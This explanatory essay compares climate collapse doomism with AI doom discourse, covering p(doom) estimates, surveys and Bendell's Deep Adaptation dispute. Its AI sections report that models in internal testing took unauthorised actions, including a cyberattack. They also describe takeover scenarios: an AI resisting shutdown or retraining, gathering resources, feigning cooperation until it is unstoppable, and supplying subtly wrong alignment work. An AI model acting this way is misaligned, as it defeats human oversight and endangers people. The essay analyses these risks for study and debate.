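# Climate collapse movements and AI doom discourse compared

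## What are climate doomism and AI doom?

Climate doomism is the belief that climate catastrophe or social collapse is now unavoidable, or nearly so. AI doom is human extinction, or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, caused by artificial intelligence. People also use the phrase for the belief that this is likely. Both beliefs draw on serious research and have protest movements around them, and opponents call people who hold either belief "doomers". Dahlgren writes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that each debate centres on a threshold. The climate threshold is the tipping point, beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a new state, and the AI threshold is the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves.

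The two groups fear outcomes that differ a good deal in scale. Most climate doomists expect collapse, a lasting breakdown of the systems that supply food, security, shelter and order. *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), a paper downloaded more than half a million times in a year, describes dry taps, malnutrition, dependence on neighbours for food and the fear of violent death. Some people would survive that and might rebuild. Believers in AI doom usually mean an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a disaster that strikes about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic if humanity can eventually recover, and existential if it never can.

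### From climate alarm to predicted extinction

Mainstream scientists are alarmed about the climate without being doomists. More than 11,000 of them signed a 2019 statement on the "catastrophic threat" of climate change, as Davidson and Kemp (2024) note in *Climate catastrophe*. Their warnings have since become bleaker, but Woodwell Climate's *Scientists have a dire new warning about the state of the planet* (2025), which describes a "grim new chapter for life on Earth", still says it is not too late for radical action.

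Some researchers think their colleagues neglect the worst cases. In 2022 an international team that included Luke Kemp, a Cambridge specialist in existential risk, proposed a research agenda on what they called the climate endgame. According to ScienceBlog's *Climate change*, it covered outcomes from the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population to eventual extinction. The team predicted neither, but according to Fortune (2022), they argued that nobody could rule out worldwide collapse, since warming might pass thresholds that had triggered mass extinctions before.

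Bendell goes further and proposes Deep Adaptation, a framework for living with the collapse he expects. He is a professor at the University of Cumbria who works on sustainability and leadership, not a climate scientist. People planning ordinary climate adaptation, such as flood defences, irrigation and planning laws, assume that present societies will carry on. Bendell drops that assumption and asks what people should try to keep (resilience), give up (relinquishment), bring back (restoration) and make peace with (reconciliation). He says the movement that formed around the paper includes people who think collapse is only likely, so not every follower is a doomist in the strict sense.

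France has a related school, collapsology, whose best-known writers are Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens. Collapsologists study how failures in farming, finance, public health and international relations can trigger one another until a society breaks down. According to Davidson and Kemp, collapsologists expect small, self-sufficient communities to follow industrial society, and advocate trying out such ways of living in advance. Bendell reports that they also think nobody can prove that a system this complex will or won't collapse. That may well be right, but it means outsiders can check little of what collapsologists claim.

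Guy McPherson, a professor emeritus of natural resources, ecology and evolutionary biology at the University of Arizona, is at the extreme end of climate doomism. In *Killing the Natives*, he writes that all his publications since 2005 point to "the near-term demise of Homo sapiens", and he has given dates for it. Even Bendell describes him as controversial and unusual among scientists.

### From worried researchers to MIRI

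On the AI side, people place themselves mainly by their p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The psychiatrist and widely read blogger Scott Alexander (2023) collected estimates in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* that ranged from 2 per cent, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to above 90 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander settled on about 33 per cent and thought it very plausible, though less likely than not, that everyone would die.

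Some of those who take the danger seriously are founders of the field or work at AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Evan Hubinger leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He was responding to a colleague's resignation. According to The News International's *Why AI researchers are suddenly warning about humanity’s future* (2026), that episode took the debate "fully mainstream".

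The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, holds the bleakest position of any well-known group. Yudkowsky co-founded it and Nate Soares is its president (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) with anything like present methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In *The Problem*, MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in soon and forcefully.

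### How each catastrophe is supposed to happen

The climate story starts with physics that hardly anyone in the field disputes. Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat and warms the planet. Hotter and less regular weather then damages harvests. Bendell cites one projection in which Chinese yields fall by about 36 per cent for rice, 18 per cent for wheat and 45 per cent for maize by the end of the century, and another in which India loses 15 to 25 per cent of its wheat by the 2080s. In this story, hungry people then move, governments lose the ability to feed and protect those who stay, disease and war spread, and each failure makes the next more likely.

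Deep cuts in emissions could still interrupt the chain described so far. Doomists claim it is too late for that because feedbacks already sustain the warming on their own. Melting sea ice exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice, and thawing permafrost gives off methane, a strong greenhouse gas. McPherson's version adds a huge release of methane from the sea floor, a rapid collapse, and then meltdowns at many of the world's roughly 400 nuclear power stations once nobody is left to run them.

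The evidence gets weaker with each step in the argument. Thermometers record the warming, but the crop losses are model projections, and a bad harvest does not necessarily cause a state to fail. Bendell concedes that his paper does not prove collapse inevitable. He cites a 2017 review that found no grounds to predict a sudden, catastrophic release of seabed methane, though he objects that too few sensors in the Arctic measure methane. He looked for studies supporting or refuting the claim about nuclear power stations and found none.

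The AI doom story begins with companies that want to build systems able to do any mental work a person can do. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at that level. A program as good as the best AI researchers could help build its successor, and adding computing power to a machine is far easier than enlarging a human brain. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to AI systems helps them make the next, would then lead quickly to superintelligence.

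Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, rather than by writing it line by line. Afterwards, they cannot tell from the numbers why it makes a given choice. MIRI's researchers compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, yet it left people with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food became available. Training might likewise produce a system whose goals fit its makers' wishes under training conditions but depart from them later.

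On this account, an AI's competence alone is enough for humans to lose control of it. The chess program Stockfish has no malice towards its opponent, yet it gets around almost every defence. A superintelligence with an unintended goal would similarly work around attempts to switch it off or retrain it, because either would stop it from reaching the goal. It would gather money, computers and energy, since these help with nearly any goal, and it would behave well until nobody could stop it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure here could leave them no chance to try again.

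*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, has an ending in which the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and hunts the survivors with drones. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist and long-standing sceptic, quotes it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) under the heading "Really? Really?". He distinguishes the ordinary work of making AI safe from the forecast that it will exterminate everyone. Grey and Segerie also describe slower routes to disaster, in which people misuse AI to make weapons or gradually lose influence as economies and governments come to depend on it.

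Events in 2026 gave some support to the middle of the AI story. Nolan reports that models under internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This is evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but much weaker evidence that a later system would seize power permanently. Even people who are worried about AI disagree about that. In a 2023 essay, Alexander says the disagreement is mainly about the AI systems that will come before any superintelligence. If those systems are mostly cooperative, millions of them could work on alignment before a lethal one arrives. If they only seem cooperative, their solutions would be convincing but wrong, and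 researchers would have little chance of noticing. The speed of AI progress also matters, because a sudden jump would leave no time for the weaker systems to help.

### Who counts as a doomer

Davidson and Kemp divide those who warn of climate catastrophe into doomists, who see it as imminent and unavoidable, and risk realists, who see it as one possible future and study it to help prevent it. Bendell is a doomist by this definition, and the endgame researchers are risk realists. Critics often lump the two groups together. Davidson and Kemp object because they think telling people that disaster is certain is far more likely to cause fatalism, the belief that nothing one does can change the outcome, than telling them it is possible. Kemp has a stake in this distinction because he is a realist himself, and "realist" is a flattering name for one's own side. Still, the distinction is easy to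 apply because it depends on whether a person thinks the catastrophe can still be stopped.

By that standard Yudkowsky and Soares are not doomists, although Dahlgren calls Yudkowsky the archetypal AI doomer. They want to halt the building of superintelligence and think a halt would work. Their publisher, Penguin, advertises the book with the words "it's not too late to change course". A year after it came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, gave away copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They differ from Hubinger or Alexander in how probable they think disaster is if nobody intervenes. The climate distinction does not cover this difference, so one has to ask how likely a person thinks the catastrophe is as well as how avoidable. It is also debatable whether a figure above 90 per cent leaves the room for uncertainty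 that Davidson and Kemp expect of a realist.

The word "doomer" has therefore come to mean different things in the two debates. In talk about climate and civilisation, it usually implies giving up. Smith's *Don't be a doomer* describes an online subculture of despair that predicts ruin from Covid, climate change and capitalism, and has its own music and a newsletter called "OK Doomer". In talk about AI, the word often means only that someone takes the risk seriously. Lovely's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* applies it to a "small but influential community" of researchers and policy experts, and his interviewees include Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Few people would call a climate scientist a doomer for holding the equivalent view, that catastrophe is possible and worth great effort to prevent, so counts of "doomers" in the two debates would not be comparable.

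### How the two problems differ in structure

Billions of people cause greenhouse emissions, which Bendell puts at about 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only a few laboratories build the most advanced AI, and MIRI's policy depends on that small number. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for a worldwide ban and an "off-switch" that would track the necessary hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. No government could police carbon that way. But a climate agreement can succeed without full cooperation, because a country that goes on burning coal adds only its own share to the warming. Even 95 per cent cooperation might be worthless for a ban on superintelligence, since in MIRI's account a single laboratory that goes ahead is enough to kill everyone.

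Warming is also a physical process that scientists can measure. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the world was 1.1°C warmer in 2022 than in the late nineteenth century. Companies are still trying to build superintelligence, so nobody can observe how it behaves. Researchers test present systems and extrapolate to much stronger ones, and the extrapolation may be wrong. Climate doomists face a similar difficulty when they predict collapse, because no instrument measures how close a society is to it.

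The timescales hardly overlap. Bendell's movement speaks of collapse in the coming decades, and the crop projections run to the 2080s and beyond; McPherson is the exception. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive, now often give dates only years away. MIRI's staff would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected an AI able to match the research staff of an AI company sometime in 2027. Predictions this close can soon be checked, and if they are right, governments have very little time to act.

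Climate scientists have an established consensus that humans are causing warming and that it is dangerous, but this consensus does not extend to collapse. Davidson and Kemp point out that the IPCC's 2022 report gave no best guess, or even a robust range, for future economic damage. A climate doomist therefore starts from settled science and goes beyond it when predicting the social consequences. AI risk has no established consensus, and the disagreement begins much earlier. Experts dispute whether superintelligence is near, whether it would have dangerous goals and whether people could correct it, which is how informed people could arrive at estimates as far apart as 2 and 90 per cent.

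## How likely do they say catastrophe is, and where do the numbers come from?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is one of the few people to have estimated both risks on the same scale. *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes. These are his own judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI figure was three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. In 2024 he said the climate risk had fallen, because the highest emission paths had become less likely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet.

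Ord's 1 in 1,000 covers only existential catastrophe, which would mostly exclude a collapse of the kind Bendell describes, so he could still expect climate change to be severe. The AI estimates are also hard to compare, because people who quote a p(doom) often have different outcomes in mind.

### What named people say about AI

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for the death of all humans within a decade. Other well-known estimates sound similar but are for different risks. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10 to 25 per cent, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as meaning that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale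 of human civilization", which people could survive. Bengio's 20 per cent, from 2023, was likewise for an outcome he called catastrophic. Grey and Segerie list Yudkowsky at the top of the range, above 95 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at the bottom, below 0.01 per cent.

The figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his decade as "by 2030", shortening it by about six years. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list Hinton at about 50 per cent. Hinton explained in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 per cent, but that he says 10 to 20 per cent because many colleagues whose judgement he respects are less worried. Both numbers are his, and the choice between them depends on how much weight an expert should give to other experts' views.

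There is no standard method for estimating p(doom). Each person weighs how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will respond, and then names a number. Axios reports that inside an AI company 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which most people outside would not take it to mean.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the extinction question, it asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was much higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large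 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. According to Grey and Segerie, researchers who considered only the next hundred years gave a mean of 14.4 per cent.

The result depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 per cent on nearly the same question from an audience at Harvard, surveyed before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI existential risk. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in that field, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Most of them had presumably entered the field because they already thought the risk was high.

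A tournament held from June to October 2022 was meant to improve on polls. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that it brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, argued with one another and competed for prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the organisers hoped the two groups' estimates would converge, but they did not. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at about 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2 per cent for superforecasters and 12 per cent for AI experts.

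A smaller project then gave 22 people who disagreed about AI risk more time to discuss it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Months of discussion brought the two groups little closer together.

It is hard to say whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Experts know more about AI, but people who already fear it may be more likely to specialise in its risks. Experts also dropped out of the tournament more often (51 per cent, against 19 per cent of superforecasters), so those who stayed may not have been typical.

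The newest panel figures come from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' forecasts under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that it will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10 per cent. For 2050, the corresponding figures are 1 and 5 per cent. Axios describes leaps over the past year in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research, which suggests that the higher figures are now more relevant. All these figures include catastrophes far short of extinction, so they shouldn't be read as a p(doom).

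Kauk also put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied much less than the human researchers' did. This is weak evidence about the risk because the models are probably repeating published estimates. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Why experts disagree so much

To study the beliefs behind the numbers, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other group sees AI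 as an uncontrollable agent and expects sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

The camps are only tendencies, and many respondents held views from both. About 35 per cent agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 51 per cent expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some respondents evidently think the risks are overstated but still deserve researchers' attention.

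Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to MIRI's point that survival and resources help with nearly any goal. Respondents who knew it best were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). I doubt that ignorance explains much, partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in some cases a warning from a leading AI scientist, and their opinions hardly changed. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, and he didn't ask anyone for a p(doom).

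Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a compatible result in *Why They Disagree*, using a different kind of evidence. They used language models to break down the arguments guests made on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opponents disagreed mostly about what AI will do later and about what causes what, and rarely about what it can do now. LeCun, for instance, expects gradual development in which defences keep pace with attacks, whereas the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that one failure could be final. A new test result from today's systems might not change either man's view.

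### p(doom) as a product of steps

One way to find the source of a disagreement is to split the estimate into parts. Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, use four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- p1: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within the chosen period.
- p2: it takes over the most important decisions, and humans can no longer intervene.
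- p3: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p4: its goals are good at first, but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong.

Two paths lead to doom, one through p3 and the other through p4, and the total is their sum:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Suppose that someone has no idea about any of the steps and sets all four at 0.5. The chance of a takeover is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. In half of those cases the AI has bad goals from the start, which gives 12.5 per cent. In half of the remaining cases it goes wrong later and resists correction, which adds 6.25 per cent. The total is about 19 per cent, close to Bengio's figure. Moving all four factors together gives these results:

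| Value of each factor | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 0.30 | 4.6% |
| 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 19% |
| 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 53% |

Doubling every factor from 0.15 to 0.30 makes the total more than seven times larger. Raising them from 0.4 to 0.6 triples it, and I can't think of any evidence that would justify choosing one of those values over the other for all four factors. Two people who differ only moderately at each step can therefore reach very different totals.

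People can also reach similar totals for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner get 20 per cent, within Amodei's range, by treating the arrival of transformative AI as certain and takeover as fairly unlikely (p2 = 0.3, p3 = 0.3, p4 = 0.5). If someone who had set every factor at 0.5 became sure that transformative AI was coming, their total would double to 37.5 per cent, though they had learned nothing new about how dangerous it was. The same news would not change the total of someone who had already assumed it. The economists chose these factor values as illustrations, and they know of no study that has asked the experts for theirs.

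The formula covers only AI takeover, so it excludes disasters in which people use AI to make a weapon. It also treats every takeover by an AI with bad goals as doom. Yudkowsky objects more generally to such calculations, citing what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people are reluctant to assign a probability of 0.95 to any step and forget that each step assumes the previous ones have happened, so a long enough chain makes almost anything look improbable. This is a fair warning about low totals, but a forecaster can just as easily raise a total by adding more routes to disaster.

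### Where the climate numbers come from

IPCC authors follow written rules for expressing uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. When they can estimate an outcome's probability, they describe it with fixed terms. "Virtually certain" means at least 99 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "likely" at least 66. "Unlikely" means at most 33 per cent, "very unlikely" at most 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1.

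The IPCC's 2021 report estimates climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. These figures draw on the physics of feedbacks, temperature records and evidence about ancient climates. Combining them takes expert judgement, but other scientists can check each line of evidence. A "likely" range allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it, which leaves room for bad surprises.

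Forecasting actual warming also requires forecasting emissions, and the IPCC does not assign probabilities to its emission scenarios. The UN Environment Programme comes closer to a forecast by projecting warming under existing policies. In November 2025, its estimate was about 2.8°C this century, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fully carried out their pledges. A year earlier, its estimate for existing policies was 3.1°C. Each estimate carries roughly a one-in-three chance that warming will exceed it.

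Published climate probabilities cover temperature rise but not collapse. The IPCC gives no likelihood for civilisational collapse or human extinction, and neither do Kemp and the other endgame researchers. The 2022 tournament had separate questions on catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards, but none on climate change. The 2026 panel gives only a rough upper limit. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, which leaves about a third for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and everything else.

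The remaining estimates rest on personal judgement. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is one, and Bendell gives another in words rather than numbers. In 2018 he wrote that he had chosen to read the evidence as pointing to "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction", though he concedes that he has not proved collapse is inevitable. McPherson's near-certainty of extinction has even less support. The temperatures that climate doomists quote usually come from models that thousands of scientists have tested, but their claims about the end of society have the same standing as a p(doom), even when they cite those temperatures.

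### Are such numbers meaningless?

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". An insurer can work out the risk of dying in a plane crash from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody has a base rate (the frequency of similar past events). She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models to draw on. In her view, averaging many guesses doesn't help because the result is still a guess.

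Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent, but when they asked for it as one chance in some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Growiec and Prettner point out a different weakness in prediction platforms, which is that nobody can ever collect points for correctly predicting the end of humanity. Forecasters on one such platform, Metaculus, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5 per cent in March 2026.

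Still, Shendruk goes too far in concluding that AI researchers' guesses are no better than anyone else's. She cites a warning from the people who ran the 2023 survey that these researchers are not accurate forecasters, but that doesn't show that other people forecast equally well. Some forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected the best AI system to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the following June. It scored 50 per cent. A poor forecasting record is a reason to widen the range of estimates to include both worse and better outcomes.

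The main reply to the base-rate objection is that governments and companies have to decide anyway. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were negligible, even if no minister has written down a figure. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for humanity's benefit would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, so the case for safety research holds even at the superforecasters' low estimates. They also find that the planner might give up transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated. That conclusion depends more on how one weighs enormous future wealth against survival than on the probability, so a more precise p(doom) would not settle it.

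I think the lack of a base rate is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a measurement or accept an estimate just because someone famous gave it. It is not a good reason to reject rough estimates of whether a risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million, because people need those to set priorities. The same objection applies to climate collapse. Historians can study regional societies that fell, sometimes during droughts, but no worldwide industrial society has collapsed. Anyone who rejects p(doom) because it lacks a base rate should object even more to Bendell's claim that collapse is "inevitable", which is more certain than all but the most extreme AI estimates.

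## Do they say catastrophe is certain, or only if nothing changes?

The forecasts "catastrophe will happen" and "catastrophe will happen unless people change course" can have the same probability but call for different responses. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 95 per cent chance of doom if they do. The risk of doom is then 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.95). A treaty that halved the chance of anyone building it would also halve the risk, to 38 per cent. But if the risk stayed at 76 per cent whatever governments did, the treaty would not help, and the only useful response would be to prepare.

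The value of prevention therefore depends on how much it lowers the risk, so people who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is will value the same treaty differently. For someone who puts the chance of doom after superintelligence is built at only 10 per cent, the treaty cuts the overall risk from 8 per cent to 4, a reduction of 4 percentage points instead of 38.

This calculation applies less well to climate change, because each fraction of a degree adds to the damage. Someone can believe that some kind of collapse is certain and still want lower emissions to make it milder. This is roughly Bendell's position, though his wording has changed.

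### How Bendell reworded "inevitable"

Bendell published *Deep Adaptation* in July 2018 and released a second edition exactly two years later. Several key phrases differ:

| Subject | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What readers face | "an inevitable near-term social collapse" | "what I believe to be an inevitable near-term societal collapse" |
| Premise of Deep Adaptation | collapse "is now inevitable" | collapse "is now likely, inevitable or already unfolding" |
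| Climate change ahead | "disruptive and uncontrollable" | "disruptive and probably uncontrollable" |

In Scoop's *Debating The Pros And Cons Of Deep Adaptation?* (2020), Bendell says that the inevitability of collapse had always been his personal view and that the old abstract failed to make this clear. This is partly right, since he wrote in 2018 that he had "chosen to interpret the information" that way. But he also made inevitability the premise of the whole framework. When critics pointed this out, he quoted the premise as "likely, inevitable or already unfolding" and attributed those words to the original paper, although they come from the revision.

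Deep Adaptation's founder still calls collapse unavoidable in openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, but the revision opened the framework to people who think collapse is only likely.

Bendell has also consistently called for deep emission cuts. In the second edition he says they are "more critical than ever", because nobody can identify a point of no return until after it has passed. Calling for cuts is consistent with his forecast of collapse if their purpose is to prevent something worse. He regards extinction as possible rather than certain, so even he makes only a conditional claim about it.

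### The dispute of July 2020

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, all members of the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion, wrote the best-known critique, *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020). Two of them were physics PhD students, by Bendell's account. They agree that some form of collapse is plausible if governments fail to make enormous efforts, but they deny that it is inevitable and wanted Extinction Rebellion to disown the idea that it is. According to *Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020), Bendell answered the next day in a letter to his volunteers. He later annotated the essay passage by passage and counted 26 misrepresentations of his paper.

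Nicholas and colleagues first challenged Bendell's claims about Arctic sea ice. In 2018 Bendell had relied on Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge ocean physicist who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought it would add 50% to the warming that human carbon dioxide had caused. Nicholas and colleagues put that addition at about 0.4°C. They cite a summary of the research in which ice-free summers add only 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which has already happened. They also point out that Wadhams had predicted an ice-free summer by 2018, and the ice was still there. Bendell conceded that the larger figure applied to an Arctic with no ice at any time of year, and he corrected his text. He replied that he had given no date of his own, which is true, but in 2018 he had used Wadhams's estimate to declare the IPCC's calculations redundant. In the new edition he says only that they would be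 redundant if Wadhams were right.

The critics compare the 2 to 10 million tonnes of methane that escape each year from Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits with about 100 million tonnes from fossil fuels. They also object that Bendell took measurements from Arctic News, a blog that had once predicted 20°C of warming by 2040. Bendell says he used the blog only for data, which he has since replaced with published studies, and that he called the science inconclusive and did not claim a huge release was under way. He describes what he wrote accurately, but this defence weakens his main claim, because an inconclusive risk cannot show that collapse is inevitable.

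The critics also accuse Bendell of treating "non-linear" change as if it meant "unstoppable". They note that a baby's growth is non-linear, yet it eventually stops. Bendell accepted the distinction but called it irrelevant, because natural processes as massive as melting ice are probably beyond human control. He has a point about sea level, since the critics themselves expect about a metre of rise over the next few hundred years even if the world meets its 1.5°C target. But a rise that slow is poor evidence for a collapse within decades.

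Even with a correct account of the climate, Bendell's argument would have been incomplete, because he had neither defined collapse nor explained how warming would cause it. He conceded both points. His second edition defines collapse as an uneven end to normal "sustenance, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning", and for the mechanism he refers readers to Servigne and Stevens. The lack of a mechanism is probably his most damaging concession, because he needs one to show that collapse is inevitable.

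Bendell has a better case on human extinction. The critics treat McPherson's chain of nuclear meltdowns as a scenario Bendell takes seriously, but Bendell says he was describing what other people believe. The 2018 text supports him, although he did not add an explicit statement of disagreement until 2020.

The two sides disagree most deeply about whether it is too late. In The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?*, the critics say that human action is still the main influence on the future climate. Bendell replies to a similar passage in their longer essay by asking, "Who is we?" He points out that emissions have kept rising through forty years of discussion and activism, and argues that the economic system depends on growth. He thinks that whether the world can stay below 2°C is partly a question for social and political science, and that it looks impossible. Both sides could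 be right, because the critics are talking about what people could do and Bendell is talking about what he expects them to do.

The last charge against Bendell is that his message discourages people. Nicholas and colleagues say it makes no sense to practise civil disobedience against governments that are about to collapse. They cite a survey of 50,000 people in which those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to act or to support climate policies. *Facts on Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2020) cites press reports that his paper inspired radical activists, and elsewhere he writes of the power of having nothing to lose. Both effects may be real. People who read a long academic paper and then join a protest movement are unusual, and the survey is a better guide to everyone else. But it doesn't show that the belief causes the inaction, because people who don't want to act may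 find it convenient to believe that action is useless.

### Franzen's essay and warming after net zero

The novelist Jonathan Franzen made a similar argument to a much larger audience in *What If We Stopped Pretending?*, published by The New Yorker in September 2019. He wrote that people should admit they cannot prevent a climate apocalypse, so that they can prepare for it. He took 2°C of warming as the point of no return. His pessimism, like Bendell's, came largely from politics. Staying below 2°C would require every major polluting country to adopt drastic measures and vast numbers of people to accept higher taxes and a different way of life, and he did not believe human nature would change enough for that. He still favoured cutting emissions, partly because it would delay the worst effects.

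Many people who share this pessimism also believe that decades of further warming are already unavoidable. That belief often comes from calculations that hold the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant, which would require people to keep emitting some. If net emissions fall to zero, the oceans and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which tends to cool the surface. The deep ocean, which lags behind the surface, gradually takes up less heat, which tends to warm it. The two effects roughly cancel, so the surface temperature stays about the same.

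The IPCC's 2021 report, its latest full assessment of the physical science, estimates that once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, further temperature change will be close to zero, and probably less than 0.3°C in either direction over the following half-century. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner et al., 2023) stresses that the uncertainty is substantial, particularly over longer periods. The estimate covers only carbon dioxide. Methane and other gases also affect temperature, and burning less fossil fuel removes particles that currently shade the planet. A stable temperature would not undo existing damage, and the sea will keep rising for centuries.

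Even so, the finding means that most future warming depends on future emissions. It is strong evidence against the claim that temperatures must keep rising whatever people do, though some systems may have their own thresholds. It doesn't show whether governments will reach net zero, so it doesn't refute Franzen's political argument.

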